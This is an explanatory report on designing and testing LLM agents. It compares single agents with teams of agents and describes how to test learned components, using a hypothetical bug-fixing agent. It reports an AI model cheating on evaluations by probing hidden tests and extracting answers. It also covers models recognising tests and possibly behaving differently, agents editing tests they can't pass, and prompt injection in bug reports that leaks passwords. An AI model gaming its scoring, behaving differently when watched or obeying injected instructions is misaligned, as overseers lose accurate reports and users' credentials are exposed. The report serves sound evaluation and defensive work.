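According to the post, every part of a scaffold is based on an assumption that the model can't do something alone, which can become outdated. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too soon when it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers periodically started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. They dropped these restarts with Opus 4.5, a later model that mostly lacked the problem.

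The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once. The new version performed worse, and it was hard to tell which missing parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time and checking the effect. After the release of Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed to work feature by feature, and it ran coherently for over two hours while building a music program. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The engineer also moved the evaluator to the end of the run, where it still found serious gaps, including a record button that did not record.

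This is one engineer's account of a few runs, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes in general, but it is a good reason to change one thing at a time.

Removing parts of a system because they don't improve its performance is risky when those parts are safety checks, since performance tests may not include the rare failures the checks are meant to stop. For example, the bug-fixer's human approval step is there to stop a rare bad merge. If the team removes that step and retests the agent on its two hundred old bugs, the agent will probably fix just as many as before, and faster, which will make the step seem unnecessary. Before removing a safety check, the team should test the system with the failures the check is supposed to catch, such as a bug report that tells the agent to copy out passwords.

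### Why a small start can be safer

The safety argument for prototype-and-expand is that early mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If the first bug-fixer can only correct spelling in error messages, and an engineer reads every change, the likely worst result is a strange message that the engineer rejects. The team may still learn something important, such as that the agent edits a test when it can't make the test pass, and can deal with this before the agent is allowed to merge anything.

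The team also has a working system at every point. If a new tool causes trouble, the team can remove it and go back to the previous version. Adding only one tool at a time makes the cause of a problem easier to find. A team that builds the parts separately may not see the whole agent run until late in the project, when several faults can appear together.

The harm a prototype can do depends on what it can reach and how soon someone can notice and reverse its actions, not on its size. A ten-line script with an administrator's password can delete a customer database on its first run. Brooks could run his first robot in real rooms because a slow collision does limited damage. The bug-fixer's team should use real code and real bug reports for the same reason Brooks used real rooms, but it needs to keep them in a sandbox.

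Early failures also have to resemble later ones. An agent that corrects spelling has little chance to leak a password or misunderstand a payment rule, so a clean record at that job is weak evidence of how it will handle harder ones.

### What a small start can hide

An agent can gain a lot of authority without anyone deciding to grant it. In the first month, the team lets the bug-fixer read reports from customers. In the second, it gives the agent access to a configuration file so that it can reproduce bugs, and in the third it lets the agent download missing libraries. Each change looks minor, but together they let the agent read an attacker's instructions, find a password in the file and send it over the internet.

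Reviewing each tool separately would miss this problem, and the number of combinations rises quickly, from 10 pairs with five tools to 45 with ten. Iterative enhancement doesn't prevent the problem on its own, because a project control list covers the work to do, not who may approve more access. A gate can help if the reviewers consider everything the agent could do after the change.

Early choices can also become hard to change. Anthropic describes an early design for running agents in which code generated by Claude ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials, so a hostile instruction that got Claude to run the wrong code could have exposed them. Anthropic later separated the code from the credentials. Bui likewise replaced several early choices in OpenDev. One was to use separate agent types for planning, exploring code and building web pages, which became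 awkward when an agent needed two of those skills. Another was to build the agent's prompt only when the first request arrived, so tools that users connected later were missing from the prompt until someone refreshed it.

These cases show that a team can undo early choices, but they come from developers who had the time and authority to rebuild. A company with thousands of customers on the old design may decide that the change costs too much. Iterative enhancement includes redesign, but customers mostly ask for new features rather than better separation of credentials.

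Some choices are so hard to reverse that the team should make them before the first prototype. The bug-fixer needs its own account, so investigators can distinguish its actions from the engineers'. It also needs a complete log, a way for people to stop it, and credentials that generated code can't read. If the team adds the log months later, it can't recover what the agent did before then. The search method and the prompts can stay rough for much longer, since they are fairly easy to replace.

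A prototype may still be too small to show what goes wrong at full size. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test on 200 bugs has about a 2% chance of showing it. A company that makes 1,000 runs a day should expect it about once every ten days.

Other hazards appear only as the system grows. Fifty copies of a bug-fixer, for example, may edit the same file or undo each other's repairs. Human review also becomes harder. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each patch can check five in under an hour, but a hundred would take almost 17 hours, so approval would become a formality. The team can look for some of these problems early by running fifty copies in a sandbox and by slipping faulty patches into a realistic day's workload to see how many the engineer catches.

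## Which approach has worked better when compared?

Researchers have often compared finished systems, usually by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents that divide the work. None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned the construction method, for example by having some developers plan top-down and others start with a prototype. A finished system doesn't show how it was built, since a team of four agents may have been planned from the start or may have grown out of one agent over a year.

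The comparisons can still help a developer decide what to build first. A developer loses little by starting with one agent if it does as well as a team, but has a reason to divide the task among several agents early if the team does much better.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five arrangements, which made 260 combinations in all because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Prompts and tools stayed the same across arrangements:

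- **Single:** one agent works in a loop.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands work to three agents and checks what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

| Benchmark and task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
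|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: analyse companies | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench: office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| PlanCraft: craft items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix reported bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
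| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |

Averaged over all the results, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but there were very large gains and losses. The trajectories help explain them. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this research one search after another and covered less material. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. In the centralised team, only the third agent did necessary work. The first was assigned the recipe, although the lookup was instant, and the second was assigned the inventory, which every agent could already see.

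The bug-fixing result is closer to a tie than a loss. Each model attempted only 20 bugs per arrangement, so the gap between the single agent and the best team is about two runs in 160.

Kim and colleagues also estimated that, relative to a single agent, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They suggest that an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while an independent team passes it straight on. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text of the runs, and aren't relative failure rates. Independent teams failed about 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for a single agent and 54% for a centralised team. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other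 measures such as efficiency.

The breakdown by type of error is more useful to a designer. Agents lost track of an earlier fact at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. But more communication also led to errors, with hybrid teams misreading messages or confusing their assignments at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

The researchers conclude that extra agents are no longer worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding. It is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to catch. But the statistical term that tests whether the single agent's score changes the value of extra agents does not hold up under their strictest check (p = 0.105). The term that does hold up is the score itself, which largely reflects how easy the task is. The office tasks are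 also an exception, since the debating team improved slightly on a single agent that already scored 63%. The 45% threshold is therefore a rough guide for developers.

### Giving both the same budget

Teams usually do more work than a single agent, which may explain part of the finance gain. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total reasoning tokens, but their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralised team up to 45 between them. The centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent.

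Several studies from 2026 controlled the budget more directly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela, gave both designs the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. *PACE* (2026) breaks the results down by budget. With 100 tokens, debating agents were 7.7 percentage points ahead of the single agent, but that budget cut off the reasoning of both designs. The single agent was ahead by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

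*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reported a similar result on 134 household tasks in a text-based game. The researchers used automated search to improve both a single agent and a three-role team, allowing each the same total number of model calls. The team completed two more tasks than the single agent (1.5 percentage points), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When they let the team use two to three times as much computation, both designs completed 73.9% of the tasks.

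Which approach works better can depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared agents that write formally verified code, which comes with a proof that a computer can check. Dividing the proof into subgoals worked better with Gemini 3, but a single line of work was better with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The divided version made progress easier for people to follow, and in a few larger tests it kept improving over hundreds of model calls.

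A team of agents can still outscore a single agent when their computing budgets aren't held equal. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on a newer version of the command-line benchmark and 91.9% in a mode that uses several agents. A customer may be happy to pay for that 3.1-point gain, but it is evidence for dividing the work only if a single agent with the same extra computation would have gained less.

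The best team size isn't settled either. Kim and colleagues estimate that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning, although one of their weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. This result concerns only token use, and the total kept rising as the group grew.

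### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked at failures instead of scores. Experts studied 150 trajectories and worked out a list of 14 ways to fail, which different annotators then applied with high agreement. An LLM used the list to label more than 1,600 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks. The failures fell into three groups:

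- **System design, including poor specification: 44.2%.** Agents repeated steps, ignored requirements or didn't notice that they had finished.
- **Poor coordination: 32.3%.** Agents withheld information, made assumptions when they should have asked, or acted against their own reasoning.
- **Weak checking: 23.5%.** The system stopped too early, skipped a check or checked the wrong thing.

Poor specification accounts for a smaller share of failures than the 44.2% figure suggests. Repeated steps make up 15.7% of all failures, and not recognizing when a task is finished makes up another 12.4%. A single agent could make either mistake. The study has no single-agent runs, so it can't show how many of these failures came from dividing the work.

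A better division of work among agents can help without a better model. ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company, wrote a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess, and its reviewer agents missed the problem. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success improved by 15.6%. Clearer role descriptions alone improved it by 9.4%. Many tasks still failed after these changes.

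Letting agents talk to each other can create new errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Most failures involved correcting errors and reaching agreement, and many appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the group suppressed it. The million-step puzzle solver avoided this problem because its voters didn't see each other's answers.

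### Coding agents since 2024

The history of bug-fixing agents complicates any simple contest between the two methods. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether fixing bugs required an autonomous agent at all. Their system used an LLM in three fixed phases:

1. **Find the fault.** The model picked suspicious files from a map of the project, while a text search added others. The model then narrowed these to functions and finally to the places to edit.
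2. **Write repairs.** It produced several candidate patches.
3. **Check them.** It wrote tests to reproduce the bug. Ordinary software ran these and the project's existing tests, then ranked the patches.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at about $0.70 per bug. That was the best result among open-source systems at the time. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

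Agentless was simpler than the agents it beat, and people often remember it as a victory for simplicity. It also divided the work from the top down, since the researchers chose the phases in advance and the model never decided what to do next. This design suited the models of 2024. Xia and colleagues argued that agents of that time were easily confused by the number of possible actions and poor at discarding misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil the rest of a run.

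Newer coding agents mostly leave the order of work to the model, as in the Codex loop. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven frontier models in Anthropic's Claude Code, another such agent, on research tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. Developers still use a main agent that hands selected jobs to helpers, so the personal blog post *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) goes too far in claiming that developers had learned by 2025 that teams of agents were the wrong tool for focused coding.

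A recent project that planned nearly everything first got very good results. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten Linux utilities. Agents first turned each program's manual into a checklist and a set of tests. They then wrote a design, which a separate critic reviewed, and only after that wrote the code, one checklist item at a time. In fuzz testing, which feeds programs random input, the new programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs.

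This is good evidence that top-down planning can work when a detailed specification already exists. It doesn't show that planning beats a prototype, since the comparison was with programs written by people. Although these utilities were well documented, the agents still found gaps in the manuals during testing and had to go back and resolve them.

### Task performance and safety

Nearly all of these studies measure whether a system finished its task and what it cost. None of the comparisons between single agents and teams reports whether an agent opened a forbidden file, leaked a password or exceeded its instructions. A working patch gets full marks on SWE-bench even if the agent read the company's passwords while writing it. Shafique and colleagues do test the program that the agents wrote for crashes and hangs, but a program can pass those tests even if the agents acted carelessly while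 writing it.

The scores therefore don't show that either approach is safer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a team's failure modes may differ from those of its members, so a developer can't assume that a team is safe because each member is.

### Conditions that favour each approach

Dividing a task early makes most sense when its parts don't depend on each other. This independence matters more than the task's difficulty. Kim and colleagues rated the finance and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, yet teams of agents gained up to 81% on the finance tasks and lost up to 70% on the Minecraft tasks. When each step depends on the last, a single agent can keep the whole history in view, while a team has to condense it into messages. Starting with a single agent is probably better for such tasks, and for tasks whose structure nobody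 knows yet.

Dividing a task also requires checkable intermediate results. Otherwise, a wrong answer from one part becomes the starting point for the next. In *Agentless*, the check is a test that reproduces the bug. In the centralised teams, the orchestrator provides a weaker check. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development and concluded that checkable output is the main thing that makes adoption possible. Agents were most mature in testing and operations, where running the software gives a clear result. The review covers both simple and divided systems, so it is stronger evidence for checking in general than for using teams. Iterated decomposition also relies on checking, since it divides a step only after a test has shown that the step fails.

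The choice of approach also depends on how much harm a mistake could do, although none of the comparisons varied this. Building a prototype first suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, while setting limits first is better where they can't be undone. Industrial practice is consistent with this. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that companies dealt with very different problems by confining agents to limited actions whose results they could check, but only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry.

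### A combined policy

These conditions suggest using each method for a different part of development. Developers would work from the top down on safety, listing the outcomes they must prevent and deciding who or what holds each dangerous permission. They would build capability up from a prototype, starting with one working agent and dividing its work only where tests show a benefit. This is an inference from the evidence, and none of the studies here tested it.

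The evidence for adding capability in stages is fairly good. A single agent matched or beat teams on most tasks when their budgets were equal. The best arrangement also depended on the task and the model, so a developer can't reliably choose it in advance. The main drawback is delay. For example, a finance company that began with one agent would miss a large improvement until it tried a team.

Adding one piece at a time can also lead developers to give up on a design too soon. In the web research tasks, a single agent scored 32%, three agents working separately scored 21%, and three agents that debated scored 35%. A developer who added parallel agents first and saw the score fall might never try letting them debate. Developers can avoid this by testing a few complete arrangements in a sandbox as well as single additions.

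There is less evidence for setting authority from the top. Every arrangement in the comparisons had the same tools and permissions, so the case for it still depends on the earlier arguments for limits enforced by code. The team also has to revise its list of hazards when tests or real use reveal a new one.

For the bug-fixer, the company would first list the outcomes it fears most, such as a leaked password, deleted data, a weakened test or a bad merge. It would block the agent's access to the passwords and the merge credential, then run one agent on its two hundred old bugs.

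Suppose the agent fixes 120 of them and the team sorts the 80 failures by cause:

| Failures | Cause | What the team tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the reported problem | A reviewer that compares the running program with the bug report |
| 25 | The fault appears separately in the website, the phone app and the server | Three agents that search in parallel and report to one orchestrator |
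| 25 | The repair needs a long chain of edits, each dependent on the last | Better tools or instructions for the single agent |

The team should compare each change with a single agent that gets the same extra computation, and test both on bugs the team did not study when designing the change. If the parallel searchers fix 12 of the 25 scattered faults and the single agent also fixes 12, the company has no reason to keep three searchers. If the searchers fix more but need access to customer records, the team still has to return to its list of hazards and decide whether any part of the agent should have that access.

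## How does testing change when a component is learned?

Developers who set an agent's authority from the top down and grow its capability from a prototype need to test both. Software engineers already know how to test the code that enforces the bug-fixer's permissions. The model that diagnoses the bugs needs different tests, because no written requirement specifies what it should output for every bug report.

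### A permission check and a bug-diagnosing model

Suppose the bug-fixer may edit files only in the login folder, and a small program checks each edit against this rule. An engineer who tests the program starts from the requirement that it allow edits to files in the login folder and refuse all others. The engineer then lists input classes, which are groups of inputs that the program should treat alike. The requirement determines the expected output for each class.

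| Input class | Example | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| File in the folder | login/form.py | Allow |
| File elsewhere | payments/card.py | Refuse |
| Path that leaves the folder (two dots mean "go up one folder") | login/../payments/card.py | Refuse |
| Folder with a similar name | login-old/form.py | Refuse |
| Link in the folder to a file elsewhere | login/shortcut, which opens payments/card.py | Refuse |

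One example can represent its whole class because the same few lines of code handle every member. After running the tests, the engineer measures coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests ran. A branch that never ran often means the list is missing a class. These steps don't prove that the program is correct, but a colleague can read the whole requirement, code and tests to look for gaps because all three are short.

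The same engineer now has to test the model that reads a bug report and names the faulty line. "Name the line that causes the bug" is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't specify which line that is. The engineer can get an answer from past repairs for the company's two hundred old bugs, but nobody has one for a new bug until someone diagnoses it.

Input classes are less useful too. The engineer can sort reports into clear and vague ones, but no piece of code handles all the clear ones in the same way, so a correct diagnosis of one is weak evidence about the next. Line coverage is almost useless, because nearly every report runs the same lines of model code with different numbers, and a single test could therefore reach full coverage.

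### No certain judge of correctness

The team couldn't write the missing specification just by being more careful. Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning exactly when they can't express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on data. If the team could write complete rules for finding faults, it could put them in an ordinary program and wouldn't need the model.

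An "oracle" is whatever testers use to judge whether an output is right. The permission check's requirement is a nearly perfect oracle, but the diagnosing model has only partial ones. The record of an old repair may show a fix in the login form when the model locates the bug in the server, and the server may be the better place to fix it. A test that reproduces the bug is stronger evidence, but it can miss the same bug in the phone app. A diagnosis can also name the correct file but the wrong function, so the team has to decide how to score partly right answers.

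### Small differences that change the output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code-repair agent. The same bug report can lead to different tool calls in different runs, so testers have no single correct trajectory to compare them with. If the agent's diagnosis happens to begin with "The form", the rest will probably explain what is wrong with the form, whereas if it begins with "The server", the agent might open other files and write a different patch. Always picking the most probable token removes one source of variation, but tools and files can still change between runs.

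Regression testing is less reliable when a component is learned. Engineers rerun old tests after a change and treat a new failure as a sign that the change broke something. But if an agent solved a bug last week and fails to solve it today, it may have always failed on that bug one time in five, even before the change.

A slight change to the input can also change the output greatly. A programmer chose where the permission check switches from "allow" to "refuse", and anyone can read that boundary in the code. A trained model's boundaries result from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody chose them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models records of past runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of bug-fixing runs as tests when the question asked about the motivation behind the run, but more than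 89% of the same runs when it asked where the run came from. The two questions differ a little in meaning, since a test can contain a practical task, but a tester who had tried only one of them would have drawn a very misleading conclusion.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models can get the same test score and behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. Training favours models that score well, so when many models tie, arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training decide which one the developers get.

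In one study, researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random starting point. On the standard test, the 50 copies were right 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so one copy might get 17% right and another 22%. Scores on the standard test did not reliably predict scores on the distorted images, so picking the copy with the best standard score would not have helped. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, had the same problem, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

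In another experiment, two models for detecting eye disease gave similarly reliable confidence scores for images from the four types of camera in their training data, but the reliability of their scores differed markedly on a fifth type. A further experiment compared 100 versions of a language model that worked out whom a pronoun referred to. Their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

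D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data that would affect every retrained copy of a model. Doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious spots in some skin images, for example, and a model learned to rely on the ink. Retraining on the same images would probably produce the same fault. An underspecified process gives different copies different faults, so a team that tested last month's model can't assume that its retrained replacement has the same weaknesses.

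These models are much smaller than the ones in today's agents, so the size of the spread may be different in those agents. The mechanism probably still applies, because models can reach the same score on familiar cases in different ways. For example, two diagnosing models might each get 120 of the company's 200 old bugs right. One follows the data through the code, while the other mostly picks whichever file changed last, which often works because recent changes caused most of the old bugs. The second model will do badly on a fault that has been in the payment code for ten years. Testing both models on another 200 bugs of the usual sort wouldn't reveal the difference, but testing them on 20 faults in old code probably would.

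### Changing one part changes others

Parnas wanted modules that engineers could change without disturbing the rest of the program. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this very hard, because a model combines all its inputs and a change in one can alter how much weight the others get. They call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to training data and settings as well as inputs. For example, a paragraph about coding style in the bug-fixer's prompt might change its diagnoses, even though style has nothing to do with them.

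Improving one component can also make the whole system worse. If a component has a consistent error, a model that uses its output may learn to compensate, and correcting the error then makes the model's results worse. When a system combines the outputs of several models, as in voting, replacing one model with a more accurate one can lower the combined accuracy if its remaining mistakes match those of the others.

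*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured such effects in a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote possible captions from those words without seeing the picture, and a ranker chose one. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component, fed the corrected output back into the system, and had people rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

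| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: words for activities | 57.1% |
| Detector: words for objects | 69.1% |
| Detector: both | 68.0% |
| Language model: implausible or clumsy captions | 59.3% |
| Ranker: final choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activity words made the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 points amounts to only seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Better detection also did not help more than better ranking, contrary to what the system's designers had expected.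 After changing a learned component, a team needs to retest the components that use its output, even if the new version does better on all of its own tests.

### When the model recognises the test

A permission check treats a test file like any other file unless a programmer writes code to do otherwise, but a capable model can detect that a task looks artificial without being programmed to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Testers want to know what the model will do in real use, and a model that can tell tests from real use could behave differently in each.

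Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and picked the questions that worked best for each model. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, so later models may well do better.

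The researchers asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not check whether the models then behaved differently. The models were also partly recognising writing style, since every judge found one Claude model's runs more like real use than other models' runs.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. The distinction is useful because developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its tests, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. How often the remarks appear also depends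 heavily on the model and the test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.5, which show such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to do so. By adjusting its internal activity during a test, they got it to behave as it did with real users. The experiment shows that the problem is possible, though the researchers created it on purpose. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't cover models that notice a test and don't mention it. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment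 assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it would in real use. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a benchmark is alongside its results. The bug-fixer's team could ask the model whether each old bug looks like a test and rewrite any that do, for example by replacing a company name such as "Example Ltd" that appears in every report.

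### When the model exploits the scoring

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

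GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In some runs, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

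| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for skills that don't help when there is no hidden answer to find. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

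*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they put more effort into reasoning, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. Finding no faults in a permission check is good news, but finding none in a capable model could mean either that it behaves well or that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. More tests of the same kind may not show which is true.

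### Tests that don't need a full specification

Testers have developed several methods for components without a complete requirement. Each gives partial evidence, so the bug-fixer's team would use them together.

Metamorphic testing lets testers check how two outputs relate without knowing the right answer to either. For example, renaming the variables in a faulty program doesn't change its behavior, so the model should still flag the same line. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) applies this idea to faults that a model has already found. It rewrites the programs without changing what they do, then prompts the model again with no memory of the first attempt. Testers can also check that the output changes when it should. Once an engineer has repaired the line, the model should stop flagging it. A program can generate thousands of metamorphic tests, but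 a model that always flags the same wrong line passes every test that checks only for consistency.

A behavioural test suite lists the things the model should do and has a group of cases for each. The bug-fixer's suite might have groups for reports with spelling mistakes, reports that blame the wrong file, faults in old code, and reports containing hidden instructions. D'Amour and colleagues call such checks stress tests, and they are the main defence against underspecification. The team should look at each group separately. If the model diagnoses 178 of 190 website bugs and 2 of 10 phone app bugs, its overall score is 90% even though it misses most phone app bugs. A suite covers only the behaviour that someone thought to include.

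Running the same case several times shows how much the output varies. Suppose the bug-fixer repairs 120 of two hundred bugs in every run. It may be fixing the same 120 each time, in which case the other 80 are beyond it. Or it may have a 60% chance with every bug, in which case five attempts would give it about a 99% chance of fixing any particular one at least once. That helps only if something can pick out the good patch. The purpose of the test also affects what counts as a pass. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but has only about a 33% chance of succeeding in all five, which is the more relevant number for an agent that works without supervision. (The number of runs a team needs depends on how rare and how serious the failure is.)

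Hidden test sets guard against a model or team that has learned the test. The team might use 150 of its old bugs during development and keep the other 50 hidden. If the agent fixes 75% of the familiar bugs but only 50% of the hidden ones, the team has probably tuned its prompts to particular cases. The hidden set becomes less reliable with use, because the team learns a little about it each time it sees a score. Public benchmarks also become less reliable when their answers get into training data, and Mirto and colleagues cite evidence that testing agents on new tasks can change their ranking. Because of METR's experience, the team should also keep the answers outside the agent's sandbox and score the work somewhere the agent can't reach.

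Finally, a second model can grade outputs that are too varied for exact comparison, such as two differently worded diagnoses of the same fault. This grader is also a learned component, so the team has to check its grades against people's. Suppose engineers grade 100 diagnoses without seeing the grader's decisions, and judge 80 right and 20 wrong. The grader accepts 78 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the engineers 90% of the time, but it accepts 40% of the wrong diagnoses. The team should therefore measure agreement separately for right and wrong outputs.

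Simpler automatic scores need the same check. In the captioning study, removing wrong words from the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 66.8%. But a standard automatic score, which counts four-word sequences that also appear in captions written by people, fell slightly from 0.294 to 0.289.

Many developers don't yet run the tests that agents most need. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found few agent-specific tests for unusual inputs, attacks or failures over several tool calls. The study covered only public code, so some projects may run tests they don't publish.

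### Five assumptions that agents break

Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and similar autonomous systems, and describe five mismatches between the assumptions of ordinary testing and the way agents behave. In the bug-fixer, they might look like this:

| Mismatch | What ordinary testing assumes | In the bug-fixer |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or a predictable result | Two runs on one report open different files |
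| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and a limited set of interactions support claims about the whole | A vague diagnosis and a patch writer that guesses produce a bad repair together |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as explicit properties of inputs and outputs | "Ask when unsure" doesn't settle how unsure |
| Environment | A stable test set-up can stand in for real conditions | Colleagues edit the code while the agent works, and outsiders write the reports |
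| Temporal | Engineers establish correctness before release | Old notes go out of date, and a supplier updates the model |

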